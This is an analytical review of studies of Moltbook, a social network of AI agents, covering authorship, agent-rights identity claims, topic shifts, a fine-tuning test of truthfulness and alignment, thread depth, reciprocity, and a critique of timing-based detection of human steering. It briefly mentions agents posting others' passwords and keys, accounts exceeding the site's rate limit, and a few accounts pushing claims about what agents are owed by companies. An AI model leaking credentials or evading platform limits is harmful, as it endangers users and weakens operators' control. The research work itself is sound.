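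Moltbook's communities look more alike than Reddit's partly because they share more authors. A program trained to guess which of the five communities a text came from was right 60.3% of the time for Moltbook and 74.1% for Reddit. But a third of the agents wrote in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who stayed in one community, accuracy rose to 80.2% for Moltbook, compared with 73.5% for Reddit.

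Individual agents were also easier to tell apart than Reddit users. Given texts by 50 prolific authors, a program identified the right author 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit, and a large gap remained when every author contributed the same number of texts. Fixed persona files may be part of the reason, and so may templates, since text copied from a template is easy to attribute.

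The study has no sample of ordinary chatbot text for comparison, so it can't show how much of this is specific to Moltbook. The models probably account for much of it. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude. Such a small, self-selected group is weak evidence about the rest, but if many agents did run on one family of models, they would share some style.

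### Who speaks for agents as a group

The frequent "we" might suggest that agents had begun to see themselves as a group. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, tested a version of this idea on posts from 19 April to 3 May. They defined a strong identity claim as text in which the author identifies with AI agents as a category and also does at least two of the following:

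- It says that agents share a situation or a fate.
- It contrasts agents with another group, such as humans, regulators or AI companies.
- It says what agents are owed, obliged to do or threatened by.

A post saying that "we agents" all lose our memories would need something more to qualify, such as a claim that the companies have no right to erase them.

To test whether news events provoke such claims, Cha and Kim selected posts about court rulings and other legal matters, security incidents, and product launches or benchmark results, rather than sampling at random. They added 300 posts unrelated to such events for comparison and used a language model to code all the posts. Strong claims appeared in 11.9% of the legal posts and 3.0% of the comparison posts, which at first glance looks like a community reacting to laws that affect it.

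The pattern came largely from a few accounts. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the sample made any strong claim. Two authors made 44% of the 78 claims, and five made 62%. One author wrote 46% of the claims about legal events. Once Cha and Kim accounted for who was posting, the difference between legal and other posts was no longer statistically reliable.

The paper calls accounts that repeatedly return to agents' rights "frame entrepreneurs", a term from the sociology of protest for the few activists who present an event as a cause for a whole group. It makes the comparison cautiously, because an account given a suitable prompt by its operator would produce the same data. Prompting seems the simpler explanation. One operator may also run several of the accounts, so the claims may come from even fewer sources.

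The coding is the weak point. A second language model recoded 97 of the posts and agreed with the first on 68% of them, compared with about 49% expected by chance. It confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims it checked. The real number of claims is therefore uncertain and may be much smaller, and a stricter coder could change the exact shares. Still, two authors made 44% of the claims identified, and the coding errors would have to be very uneven to hide a general movement.

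Posts about events received 27–60% more comments than other posts, but strong identity claims brought no additional comments.

### From consciousness to engineering

Far fewer agents were posting on Moltbook by the time of Cha and Kim's study. Brach and colleagues counted 34,905 in the first twelve days, while Cha and Kim counted 3,479 in fifteen days. The number of posts was still almost as high, at 202,213, so the average per agent rose from about 7 to 58. The busiest account published 6,384 posts, about one every 3.4 minutes.

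Exame covered a longer period. On 1 October it used the public API to collect 24,538 posts, taken at four fixed times each day since the launch, along with 74,599 comments. It then searched the title and first 500 characters of each post for keywords.

| Subject or measure | Early phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
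| Agent engineering | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| Security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| Posts by the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |

The top titles of September were about practical problems: tool commands that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation, replies that don't guarantee a task is finished, and approvals that ought to expire. Agents posted about surveillance and corporate control when Meta bought the site in March, but what they wrote about did not change abruptly then. The sharpest change came from June onward, and Exame does not attribute it to Meta.

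The early figure for Crustafarianism seems too high to reflect religious posts alone. It is three times the figure for consciousness, whereas Brach and colleagues found the religion to be a fairly minor topic. The keywords may well have matched some of the many lobster jokes and mentions of tokens with names like CLAW on Moltbook. The decline is probably real, but part of it could be a decline in token spam.

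Ten accounts wrote 52% of the later sample, so the change of subject might reflect a change in who was posting. That can't fully explain the decline in posts about consciousness. The consciousness terms appeared in 1.1% of later posts overall, so even if the ten accounts never used them, the other accounts used them in only about 2.3% of their posts, less than half the early rate. The ten accounts could, however, explain the whole rise in engineering posts. If everyone else had stayed at 15.7%, the ten would have needed to write about engineering in only 39% of their posts. One of them, neo_konsi_s2bw, wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 later posts and describes itself as devoted to examining how agents fail.

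Three of the accounts Exame studied posted at regular intervals of about three minutes. Moltbook's published limit is one post every half-hour, so either these accounts were exempt or the site was not enforcing the limit. Another sign of automation was the 651 comments under popular posts that contained what looked like instructions or drafts. Some began with a remark that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. Evidently a language model wrote these, and the software published its working notes along with the reply. "The user" could be either a standing prompt that runs for every comment or a person who had just typed a request, so the notes don't show how closely anyone was supervising.

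Exame's percentages are rough indications. The categories overlap, so a post about permission errors can count under both engineering and security, and the magazine does not report having people check its keywords. Sampling at fixed times could capture too many or too few posts from agents that post on a daily schedule. Exame also did not retrieve long comment threads in full, and it says it used Claude to help with the research. These limitations are unlikely to reverse changes as large as those in the table, but small differences between the categories mean little.

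### Training a model on Moltbook text

Posts on a public website can end up in the text that companies use to train new models. Brach and colleagues tested what that might do by further training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the titles and texts of their 232,000 posts. They trained it at three strengths, each with more passes through the data and more adjustable parameters than the last. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts.

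They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people often hold false beliefs. The first column of scores below gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. For the second, they asked the model open-ended questions designed to bring out harmful attitudes, and another language model, DeepSeek-3.2, rated how well the answers aligned with human interests, out of 100.

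| Training | Truthfulness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 93.1 |
| Moltbook, low | 23.1 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2 | 80.0 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, low | 20.9 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4 | 86.9 |

Training on Reddit text, the control, did nearly as much damage as training on Moltbook text. The most heavily trained Moltbook model got only half as many questions right as the original. The Reddit model did slightly worse than the Moltbook model at the lowest training strength, about the same at medium strength, and clearly better only at the highest. Brach and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from training on social media text in general, and they call Moltbook "more of a harmless slopocalypse".

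The evidence for an effect on alignment is weaker than their summary suggests. They describe a consistent decline, with Moltbook scores down to 70–80, but in the table only the medium setting's score falls that far, and the high setting's score is almost back to its starting level. The margin of error for the medium score is about 15 points either way, so even that drop may be due to chance.

The test used a single base model and a single judge. It matched the two datasets by number of posts, not length, so one model may have been trained on more text. Moltbook posts would normally make up a tiny part of a company's general training set, so training on nothing else should exaggerate their effect. But a test of average scores could miss rarer problems, such as a model memorising the passwords and keys that some agents had posted.

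## How agents interacted, from crawls of the site

The crawls also record who commented on whose posts, and when. Researchers have used these records to study whether agents answered and influenced one another or mostly posted independently. Agents left a huge number of comments but rarely held conversations. Some of the site's overall statistics still resemble those of human sites, and researchers disagree about what the resemblance means.

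### How far conversations went

Comments on Moltbook form a tree beneath each post. A comment's depth is its distance from the post, so a direct reply has depth 1 and an answer to that reply has depth 2. If an agent comments on a post, the author answers, and the agent replies again, that last reply has depth 3. A thread is flat if all its comments have depth 1.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* covers the site's first three and a half days. About 95% of posts got at least one comment, and the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments got no reply, and the average comment had a depth of 1.07. The paper cites earlier research in which Reddit threads commonly reached a depth of 10 or more once a conversation developed.

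Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same in their larger crawl, which runs to 9 March. Of the threads with comments, 85.6% were flat, about 0.5% reached a depth of 3, and 91.4% had no comments from the original poster. By the figures they cite, Reddit posters take part in 30–40% of their own threads.

The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which covers 4.19 million posts, classes only 13.2% of discussions as flat, but that figure covers only discussions with at least 25 comments. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two commenters, which leaves little room for branching. In the larger discussions, the deepest comment was typically at depth 3 and rarely beyond 7. Some nesting was therefore normal in busy threads, but they grew much more in width than in depth. By the paper's estimate, threads with ten times as many comments were only about 25%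 deeper.

Both of the larger studies may somewhat understate the depth of threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler missed some nested comments, and they later retrieved the full threads for only 7,243 heavily discussed posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* excludes threads as spam if they have fewer than one distinct author per five comments. This removes floods by a few accounts, but it would also remove a sustained exchange of 25 comments among two to four agents. The filter dropped only 0.8% of posts, but such long conversations would also be rare. The crawl of the first days had neither problem, was nearly complete, and still found very shallow threads.

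*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) estimates that 9.42% of comments on Moltbook got a reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour. Since almost all the comments answered within an hour were answered in the first five minutes, agents seem to have replied to comments they happened to see while in a thread and seldom returned to it. An agent on the 30-minute schedule would visit again within the hour, but one on the four-hour schedule would not, so the estimate could miss some slower replies. The paper also finds that threads were deeper on Reddit, but it could match only 813 pairs of threads across the two sites, too few for a firm comparison.

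Zerhoudi and colleagues make the stronger claim that most comments had nothing to do with the post above them. They used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments relate to what they answer. The model classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection and 0.01% as disagreement. They also report that a comment shares 3.2% of its vocabulary with its post, though the paper gives this figure as 0.69% elsewhere.

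This evidence is weaker than it looks. The vocabulary measure divides the number of different words a post and comment share by the number of different words in the two combined, so a 20-word comment on a post with 100 different words can't score above 20%, even if every word in it also appears in the post. A thank-you or a question can respond to a post without arguing for or against it. The classifier probably also missed some disagreement, since about 36% of the discussions analysed in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* contain at least one comment with a word from a list of disagreement terms. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that comments were closer in meaning to the posts they appeared under than to random posts. Many comments were evidently on topic, though few led to anything further.

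### How often agents answered back

Reciprocity is the share of directed links between agents that are returned. A link runs from one agent to another if the first has commented on something the second wrote. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li counts 68,207 directed links, including 371 pairs of agents linked in both directions. Each pair contains two links, so 742 links were returned, or 1.09%, compared with the 20–30% Li cites for human networks.

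The same calculation reproduces the reciprocity figures in two other studies.

| Study | Data to (2026) | Directed links | Returned pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 31 January | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
| Li | 10 February | 68,207 | 371 | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% |

Reciprocity estimates vary very widely for a single site, partly because the crawls missed data. If a crawl captures a random share *p* of the links, it captures both links in a reciprocal pair only *p*² of the time, so the reciprocity it measures is *p* times the true value. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments, and Moltbook's own counter showed 14.3 million at the end of March. They therefore had at least 47% of the comments posted by their cutoff, and correcting for random gaps would raise their reciprocity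 figure to 7% at most. The true figure could be higher because nested replies were more likely to be missing than other comments, but the estimates differ too much for missing data to be the whole explanation.

Growth probably explains much of the rest. The earliest network had only 5,981 agents, who could easily come across each other again. Within days there were many more, including some that commented on almost everything. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which covers the site up to 8 February, two accounts wrote almost a fifth of all comments. An account like that creates thousands of links that nobody returns. None of these studies has recalculated reciprocity without the mass commenters, so it isn't clear how often ordinary agents answered one another after the first weekend.

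The human baselines are also only loosely comparable. The 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote for Twitter is the share of follow relationships that are mutual, and following someone back takes less effort than writing a reply. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It applies the same measures to Moltbook's activity up to 31 July and to six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create their own communities. Among groups of three accounts, one-way, one-to-many patterns of links dominated on Moltbook, while Reddit had more returned links and more chains of replies.

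By their count, only 45,507 (25%) of the 183,565 agents active on Moltbook in those six months wrote a comment, compared with 41% of active users on early Reddit.

Di Ciocco and colleagues also find that Reddit users tended to take part in communities on related subjects, while Moltbook agents moved between less closely related ones. Posts on Reddit matched their community's name fairly well, but on Moltbook the match between a submolt's name and its posts got worse over time. The agents' scattered participation may have made repeated contact less likely, since an agent that kept to its interests would keep meeting the same accounts.

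### Who did the talking and who got the attention

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one member has everything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports a Gini of 0.839 for the number of posts and comments per agent in the site's first days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 0.746 for posts alone over two months. The top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of those posts.

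Upvotes were even more unequal. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.90 in one part of their paper and 0.93 in another for upvotes per agent, and find that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. These figures are weak evidence of whom other agents admired. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had made only four posts, and across the site karma was almost unrelated to how much an agent did. As with KingMolt's score, tampering or bulk voting is a more likely explanation than popularity.

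Comments show a different pattern of attention, and one that is easier to interpret. According to the lists of top accounts in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, the ten busiest commenters wrote about 42% of all comments, while the ten agents that received the most comments got less than 2%. eudaemon_0, the agent with the messaging app, received the most, with 4,462. The busiest commenters spread their comments thinly over nearly all the other agents. A milder version of this pattern already appears in the crawl of the first days, when the median agent had commented on one other agent and had received comments from six.

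### Whether agents changed one another

Agents might have influenced each other without long conversations, by reading posts and adjusting what they wrote. Li, Li and Zhou used 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments to test whether sustained contact with other agents changed an agent's behaviour, a change they call socialization. They represented each post as a vector to compare posts, much as Goyal and colleagues did with words.

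Across the site, the mix of subjects settled after the first few days. From then on, the average vector of one day's posts was almost identical to any other day's, while individual posts stayed as different from each other as before. The stable average isn't very informative by itself, because an average over tens of thousands of posts hardly moves unless a large share of the agents change subject at once. The continuing variety is better evidence that agents weren't copying one another's interests, since copying should have made them more similar.

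For individual agents they measured semantic drift, the change in what an agent writes about over time. They took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and averaged the vectors in each half. The drift is the cosine distance between the two averages:

D = 1 − cos(**c**_early, **c**_late)

A value of 0 means the agent's average subject did not change. Most agents drifted only modestly, and those that posted most drifted least, partly because an average over more posts is steadier. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it.

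Li, Li and Zhou then tested whether agents learned from votes what to write. They divided each agent's history into runs of ten posts and picked the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each run. An agent that learned from votes would make its next ten posts more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. As a control, they repeated the calculation with the scores randomly shuffled among the posts. The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than the shuffled ones.

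This is consistent with agents ignoring votes, but agents also had little to learn from votes on Moltbook. More than half the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received no upvotes, so many of the "high" and "low" posts in a run would have been tied or nearly tied. It is also unclear whether agents looked at their scores.

In the most direct test of influence, Li, Li and Zhou compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another post with the twenty it wrote afterwards, and measured whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. They ran the same comparison with random posts from the same day, in case the whole site was moving towards a subject. Commenting made no measurable difference. They conclude that agents interacted without influencing each other, and suggest that changes in an agent's posts over time came from its model or its initial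 prompt.

The test can detect only a fairly large and lasting effect. An agent could take an idea from another agent and use it in one post without noticeably shifting the average of twenty, so the method would miss influence like the spread of the term *isnad* from AI-Noon to eudaemon_0 and beyond. The test also covers only agents that wrote about forty posts in less than two weeks. These agents were unusually active and perhaps ran on fixed scripts. Agents may have borrowed words and ideas, but there is no sign that contact with others generally changed what they wrote about.

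Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders. For each day they calculated PageRank, which gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts reply to it. Mass commenters distort this less than a simple count of comments, because an account can pass on only a share of its own score, however many comments it writes. The top accounts' share of the total score fell sharply after the first days. Fewer than ten accounts stood out on any one day, and they changed from day to day. The data cover only eleven days of very fast growth, so leaders may have emerged later.

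Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name the site's most influential users or most notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and just one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other. They take this as evidence that agents lack a shared memory of who matters. But the other 30 posts may have been ignored because they came from little-known accounts, even if agents had clear favourites. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a response.

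### Human-looking curves without conversation

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* finds that Moltbook resembles human sites in several large-scale patterns. Comments per post follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most posts get few comments or none and a small number get enormous totals. Before any filtering, 0.49% of posts held about 62% of all comments. Much of that was flooding, but the tail remained heavy after the researchers excluded the flooded posts. It fell off somewhat faster than on Reddit, so very large discussions were relatively rarer. Interest in a post faded much as it does on Twitter, with the rate of new comments roughly inversely proportional to the post's age.

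These curves and the lack of conversation are both real, since the curves don't depend on agents conversing. Suppose every agent visits the site, sees a feed that puts popular posts first, comments on one or two of them and never returns. Posts with an early lead will attract more comments, which will keep them visible and bring in still more, so a few posts will end up with huge totals. New posts will push old ones out of view, so interest will fade with age. The result is a heavy tail and a decay curve, even if no agent reads another's comment.

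The paper finds that the number of direct replies to a post grows in proportion to the total number of comments, as on Reddit. This does not establish its conclusion that agents thread their conversations much as people do, because proportional growth means only that the share of direct replies stays constant as discussions get larger, whether that share is 40% or 100%. If every thread on a site were completely flat, every comment would be a direct reply and the proportionality would be perfect.

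*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* makes a similar argument about networks. If links count in either direction, agents in the main connected group were on average 2.91 steps apart in the first days, slightly closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s. Agents' neighbours also tended to be linked to each other. Networks with both properties are called small worlds, and many have nothing to do with friendship. A few accounts that comment on everyone's posts are enough to put most agents within a few steps of each other.

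There is also direct evidence that agents can produce such patterns by copying. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that began editing a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Models in which agents just copied what was in front of them, each with a single adjustable number, reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of how many agents met on a page. Because those agents were helping one another, a heavy tail doesn't show that cooperation is absent either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, also co-written by De Marzo and Garcia, likewise attributes Moltbook's regularities to agents following majorities and popular content.

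The clearest departure from human behaviour in their Moltbook data concerns upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments, so a post with ten times the comments has about ten times the upvotes. On Moltbook they grow sublinearly, as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so ten times the comments brings only about six times the upvotes. The paper tests four possible reasons and rejects them all:

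- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes were only 0.31% of votes, and subtracting them left the exponent unchanged.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors, whatever the discussion. But the exponent stayed below 1 among authors with low, medium and high karma, and likewise when the researchers grouped authors by followers.
- Votes might stop arriving while comments continue. But posts had almost all of both within a day, and the exponent stayed below 1 when the researchers compared posts of the same age.
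- Arguments might lengthen threads without earning approval. But discussions with more agreement than disagreement had a slightly lower exponent than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook's instructions for each visit did not tell agents to upvote until about 1 March. If this made agents generally reluctant to upvote, it would lower the totals at every size but leave the exponent at 1, so it would not explain why upvotes grow more slowly than comments. Repeat commenting, which the four tests don't cover, could explain it. If an agent can comment on a post many times but upvote it only once, threads that grow through repeat commenters will gain comments faster than upvotes. The spam filter keeps such threads if they average no more than five comments per author.

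### Why there was so little exchange

Spam explains why so many posts got no comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* separates posts that carry out cryptocurrency commands, mostly for minting tokens, from posts in ordinary language. The commands made up 62.8% of all posts over the first two months, and only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the ordinary posts. They probably also explain most of the drop in the week after 5 February, when the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues connect that drop with the shorter interval between visits, but on 9 February, 96% of new posts were token commands.

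But token spam can't explain the flat threads. According to the paper, removing it makes the shallow threads and low reciprocity much less pronounced, but the paper's own counts allow for only a small change. Ordinary posts had 83.7% of all comments, so most of the evidence for shallow threads must come from them. About 18% of the threads with comments were under token posts. Even if all of those were flat, leaving them out would lower Zerhoudi and colleagues' share of flat threads only from 85.6% to about 82%. Threads were also shallow in the first three and a half days, before most of the minting. Comment spam is harder to rule out, because 34.1% of the messages in that early crawl were exact duplicates. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* removed the posts that spam had flooded, and the remaining large discussions still grew wide and stayed shallow.

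An agent can't reply to comments after its operator switches it off, and many agents did stop. Of those that Zerhoudi and colleagues saw take at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped more than two days before the crawl ended on 9 March. But half of all first comments arrived within a minute of the post, when the agent that wrote it had just been active, and an agent that stopped in March could still have replied in February. Abandonment can't explain the results on influence, because Li, Li and Zhou tested only agents that kept posting after they received votes or wrote a comment, and these agents still showed no general change. To find out how much abandonment affected replies, researchers would need to count how often agents known to have been active later returned to their own threads.

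A more promising explanation is that agents had no reason to return. Reddit notifies people when somebody replies to them, but according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, no step in Moltbook's February routine told an agent to check for replies to its own posts. This would produce the quick comments on whatever was in view, the flat threads and the absent authors found in the crawls. It would also help explain why Moltbook's threads were flatter than Reddit's even though the two sites have nearly the same layout.

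The rewritten routine of about 1 March allows a test of this explanation, because it made answering replies the top priority. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. That counts against the explanation, but the comparison has only four days of data after the change, and some agents may not yet have fetched the new file. Later crawls don't settle the question. Di Ciocco and colleagues still find mostly one-way exchanges in data up to the end of July, but probably well over half of the comments in that period date from before April, so the total could hide a later improvement. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* does report that the distribution of thread depths changed after the launch, from one peak to two. Perhaps some kinds of discussion became deeper while others did not, though the paper doesn't connect this with the instructions. A monthly count of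 how often authors returned to their threads would be a much better test, and the data for it are public.

Lack of memory is the hardest explanation to check, because the crawls don't show which agents keep memory files, so those agents can't be compared with the rest. An agent that remembers nothing between visits can't build a relationship, but it could still answer a comment, because it can read the whole thread on the site. Lack of memory therefore explains the absence of lasting partnerships and adaptation better than it explains flat threads.

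## Estimating human steering from the timing of posts

The crawls show what agents posted and whom they answered, but not whether a person had told them to. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tries to infer this from the times of the posts. An agent that runs on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can order a post at any moment, which should make the intervals less even. The paper concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and that only 15.3% of the accounts it could test were autonomous.

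The tracing of screenshots suggests that people may well have been behind many of the viral posts. The timing data add very little evidence for this, because people and unattended agents can each produce either kind of rhythm.

### How the method works

The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = s / m

Here m is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. The CoV is 0 for perfectly even posting and about 1 for a long record of posts made at random moments. Because the CoV is a ratio, an account that posts every half-hour can have the same score as one that posts every six hours.

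Li left out comments, since agents often comment in reaction to whatever they see. Li also dropped gaps of less than one second between posts, treating them as duplicate submissions. An account needed at least five posts to get a score, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the fourteen days of data had that many.

| CoV | Li's label | Accounts | Share of tested accounts | Share of all accounts |
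|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | not tested | 82.4% |

The median score was 1.08, so many accounts were close to the upper threshold of 1.0. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would bring the human-influenced share below half.

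### How the labels go wrong

The heartbeat determines when an agent visits Moltbook, but the agent doesn't have to post on each visit. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts each time, except for one silent day, could have gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours between posts. The average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.9 hours, so the CoV is about 1.1. The method would label this agent human-influenced, although nobody intervened.

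Skipped visits also keep most agents out of the autonomous category. Suppose an agent posts on each visit with probability p, regardless of what it did last time. Over a long record, its CoV is

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that skips visits at random counts as autonomous only if this value is below 0.5, which requires it to post on more than three-quarters of its visits (p > 0.75). It scores 0.71 if it posts on half its visits and 0.95 if it posts on a tenth.

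Random skipping alone doesn't raise a long record's score above 1, but ordinary events such as nightly shutdowns and schedule changes can. If the operator's machine is off at night, an agent might post hourly from nine in the morning to four in the afternoon, then stop until the next morning, which gives a score of about 1.8. The change in Moltbook's instructions on 5 February has a similar effect. An agent that posts every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for two days scores about 1.2 overall, even though it followed its timer exactly in both periods.

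The method can just as easily classify human-written posts as autonomous. If a person writes twenty posts and has a script send one every half-hour, the CoV is close to 0. The same happens if an operator types one post by hand every evening.

Li accepts that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that keeping even intervals over dozens of posts would take sustained effort. However, OpenClaw's scheduler makes this nearly effortless. In a likely example from the paper's own data, 64% of a cluster of 156 posts about minting CLAW tokens were classed as autonomous. Minting a token at steady intervals looks very much like a job somebody set up hoping to make money.

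Short records are also a problem because an account with five posts has only four gaps, which can be fairly even by chance. If such an account posts at completely random moments, it still scores below 0.5 between one time in eight and one time in five, depending on which standard formula for the standard deviation the analyst uses. Accounts in the whole tested group scored below 0.5 about as often. The paper doesn't report how many tested accounts had only five or six posts, but the average across all accounts was about four posts, so short records were probably common.

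Even a perfect timing test would miss steering through the persona file. At best, timing could detect someone intervening around the moment of posting.

### The outage as a natural experiment

Li had no accounts known to be run by hand or left alone, so the main test of the paper's labels is the early February outage. Because Moltbook had replaced every API key, operators had to reconnect their agents before the agents could post again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular (CoV above 1.0), compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that operators who were actively prompting their agents noticed the restart and returned first.

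The 36.9% is puzzling beside the 54.8% in the main results, but the full text shows where it comes from. The methods section still contains figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered ten days and required only three posts per account. In that version, 2,877 of 7,807 tested accounts were irregular, which is 36.9%. It isn't clear whether the 87.7% also comes from the earlier version. If it uses the newer labels, the right comparison is with 54.8%, and the contrast is much smaller. (An author's note says that Li worked under extreme time pressure with AI coding tools and that errors may remain.)

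A more serious problem is that the outage itself makes regular accounts look irregular. Imagine an agent that posted every four hours without fail, both before and after the site was down. Its record contains one gap of 44 hours and some number k of four-hour gaps, which gives

CoV = 10√k / (k + 11)

This is above 1 for every k from 2 to 76, and fourteen days can contain only about 73 such gaps. So the method would label all these perfectly regular agents human-influenced, however long they had been posting. The paper describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but not removing the gap left by the outage.

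This undermines the comparison with early returners. An account that posted both before the outage and in the first six hours after it must have the long gap in its record, while accounts that left before the outage or joined later do not. Early returners would therefore tend to score as irregular even if no operator had ordered a post. Some of the difference may still reflect attentive operators, but the published figures can't show how much. Recalculating the scores without the outage gap would be simple, and the paper's code is public.

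Li also draws two conflicting conclusions from the outage, and the full text does not reconcile them. In the validation, the people who steer their agents come back first. In the discussion of viral content, the reset interrupts those same people, so posts that depended on them disappear while content that agents can spread by themselves persists. But agents couldn't carry on by themselves, because each one needed its operator to reconnect it. Li acknowledges in the introduction that this was true of regular agents too. If the most active human prompters returned first, their favourite subjects should also have returned early.

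The paper also applies the method to shorter, overlapping periods. The autonomous share was lowest, at 9.2%, during the busiest time before the outage and highest, at 47.9%, in the burst after the restart. The high share after the restart doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that irregular accounts returned first, because the burst may have lasted longer than six hours, and a short period that starts after the restart doesn't include the outage gap. The paper attributes the swings partly to new accounts and partly to longer periods revealing more irregularity. Because the share varies between 9% and 48% depending on the dates chosen, it is a poor estimate of how many agents ran by themselves.

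The paper's conflicting start dates for the outage also affect its before-and-after comparisons, which use the earlier date, 31 January. If the later date is right, a full day of posts from the launch weekend is in neither the "before" nor the "after restart" group. Zerhoudi and colleagues find a spike in activity around 1–2 February, when the site should have been offline much of the time. The outage may have been partial, or some timestamps may be wrong.

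### Checks against content and ownership

Li compared the timing labels with two other possible signs of human involvement. Posts were scored for advertising, signs of a completed task (such as the word "done") and exaggerated talk about being an AI. The operator's X account was checked for a lack of followers or an automatically generated name. Neither measure was related to timing. Both associations were 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is small enough to be chance.

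According to the results section, this suggests that timing, content and ownership measure separate kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can advertise on a regular schedule or order a sincere essay on impulse. But the three measures would also be unrelated if timing were no indication of human involvement.

Under a stricter check proposed in the paper's discussion section, timing labels that only picked up random variation should show no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles. The current results show no such relationship. The discussion section still includes a rise in the share of operators with no followers, from 18.3% to 28.5%, as posting becomes less regular. This seems to be left over from the earlier version and is inconsistent with the newer test. The newer test should carry more weight, so the labels fail the check.

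Li did find a link between the timing of posts and how natural they sounded in one other comparison. Li grouped 91,792 posts by meaning into 158 clusters and had a language model rate how natural each post sounded, from 1 to 5. Clusters dominated by accounts that posted at irregular intervals averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for those dominated by regular accounts. Some of the low-scoring clusters were spam, such as 118 identical copies of the "Karma for Karma" slogan.

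Those copies illustrate the problem. Someone certainly chose to run that campaign, so "human-influenced" is a fair description. But the method attributes the uneven timing to a person interrupting a heartbeat, when it actually came from a script that sent the slogan thousands of times in a minute.

### Who posted first on six viral themes

To find out where the famous stories came from, Li searched the data for keywords on six themes, took the earliest match for each, and looked up how regularly its author posted.

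| Theme | Earliest match (UTC) | Author's CoV | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | 1.0–2.0 | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Above 2.0 | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Above 2.0 | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | 0.88 | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | not given | Too few posts | Suggested by the site |
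| Secret language | not given | Too few posts | Mixed |

The abstract says that four of the six themes traced to accounts with irregular timing, but only three did. Hostility to humans was apparently classified with them because it became much rarer after the restart, which is an alternative sign of human involvement under the paper's rules.

The paper emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. This means little, because only four of the six authors had enough posts for a score. Since 15.3% of tested accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time, and at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time. The viral themes thus seem to have started with accounts whose timing was typical of the site.

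A theme also may not have started with the earliest matching post. For consciousness, the earliest match is a post about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, made more than an hour before Dominus published its better-known post on consciousness. Li judges the earlier post too sophisticated for an untrained system and more like careful human writing. But the models that agents run on are trained, and they write this kind of essay easily.

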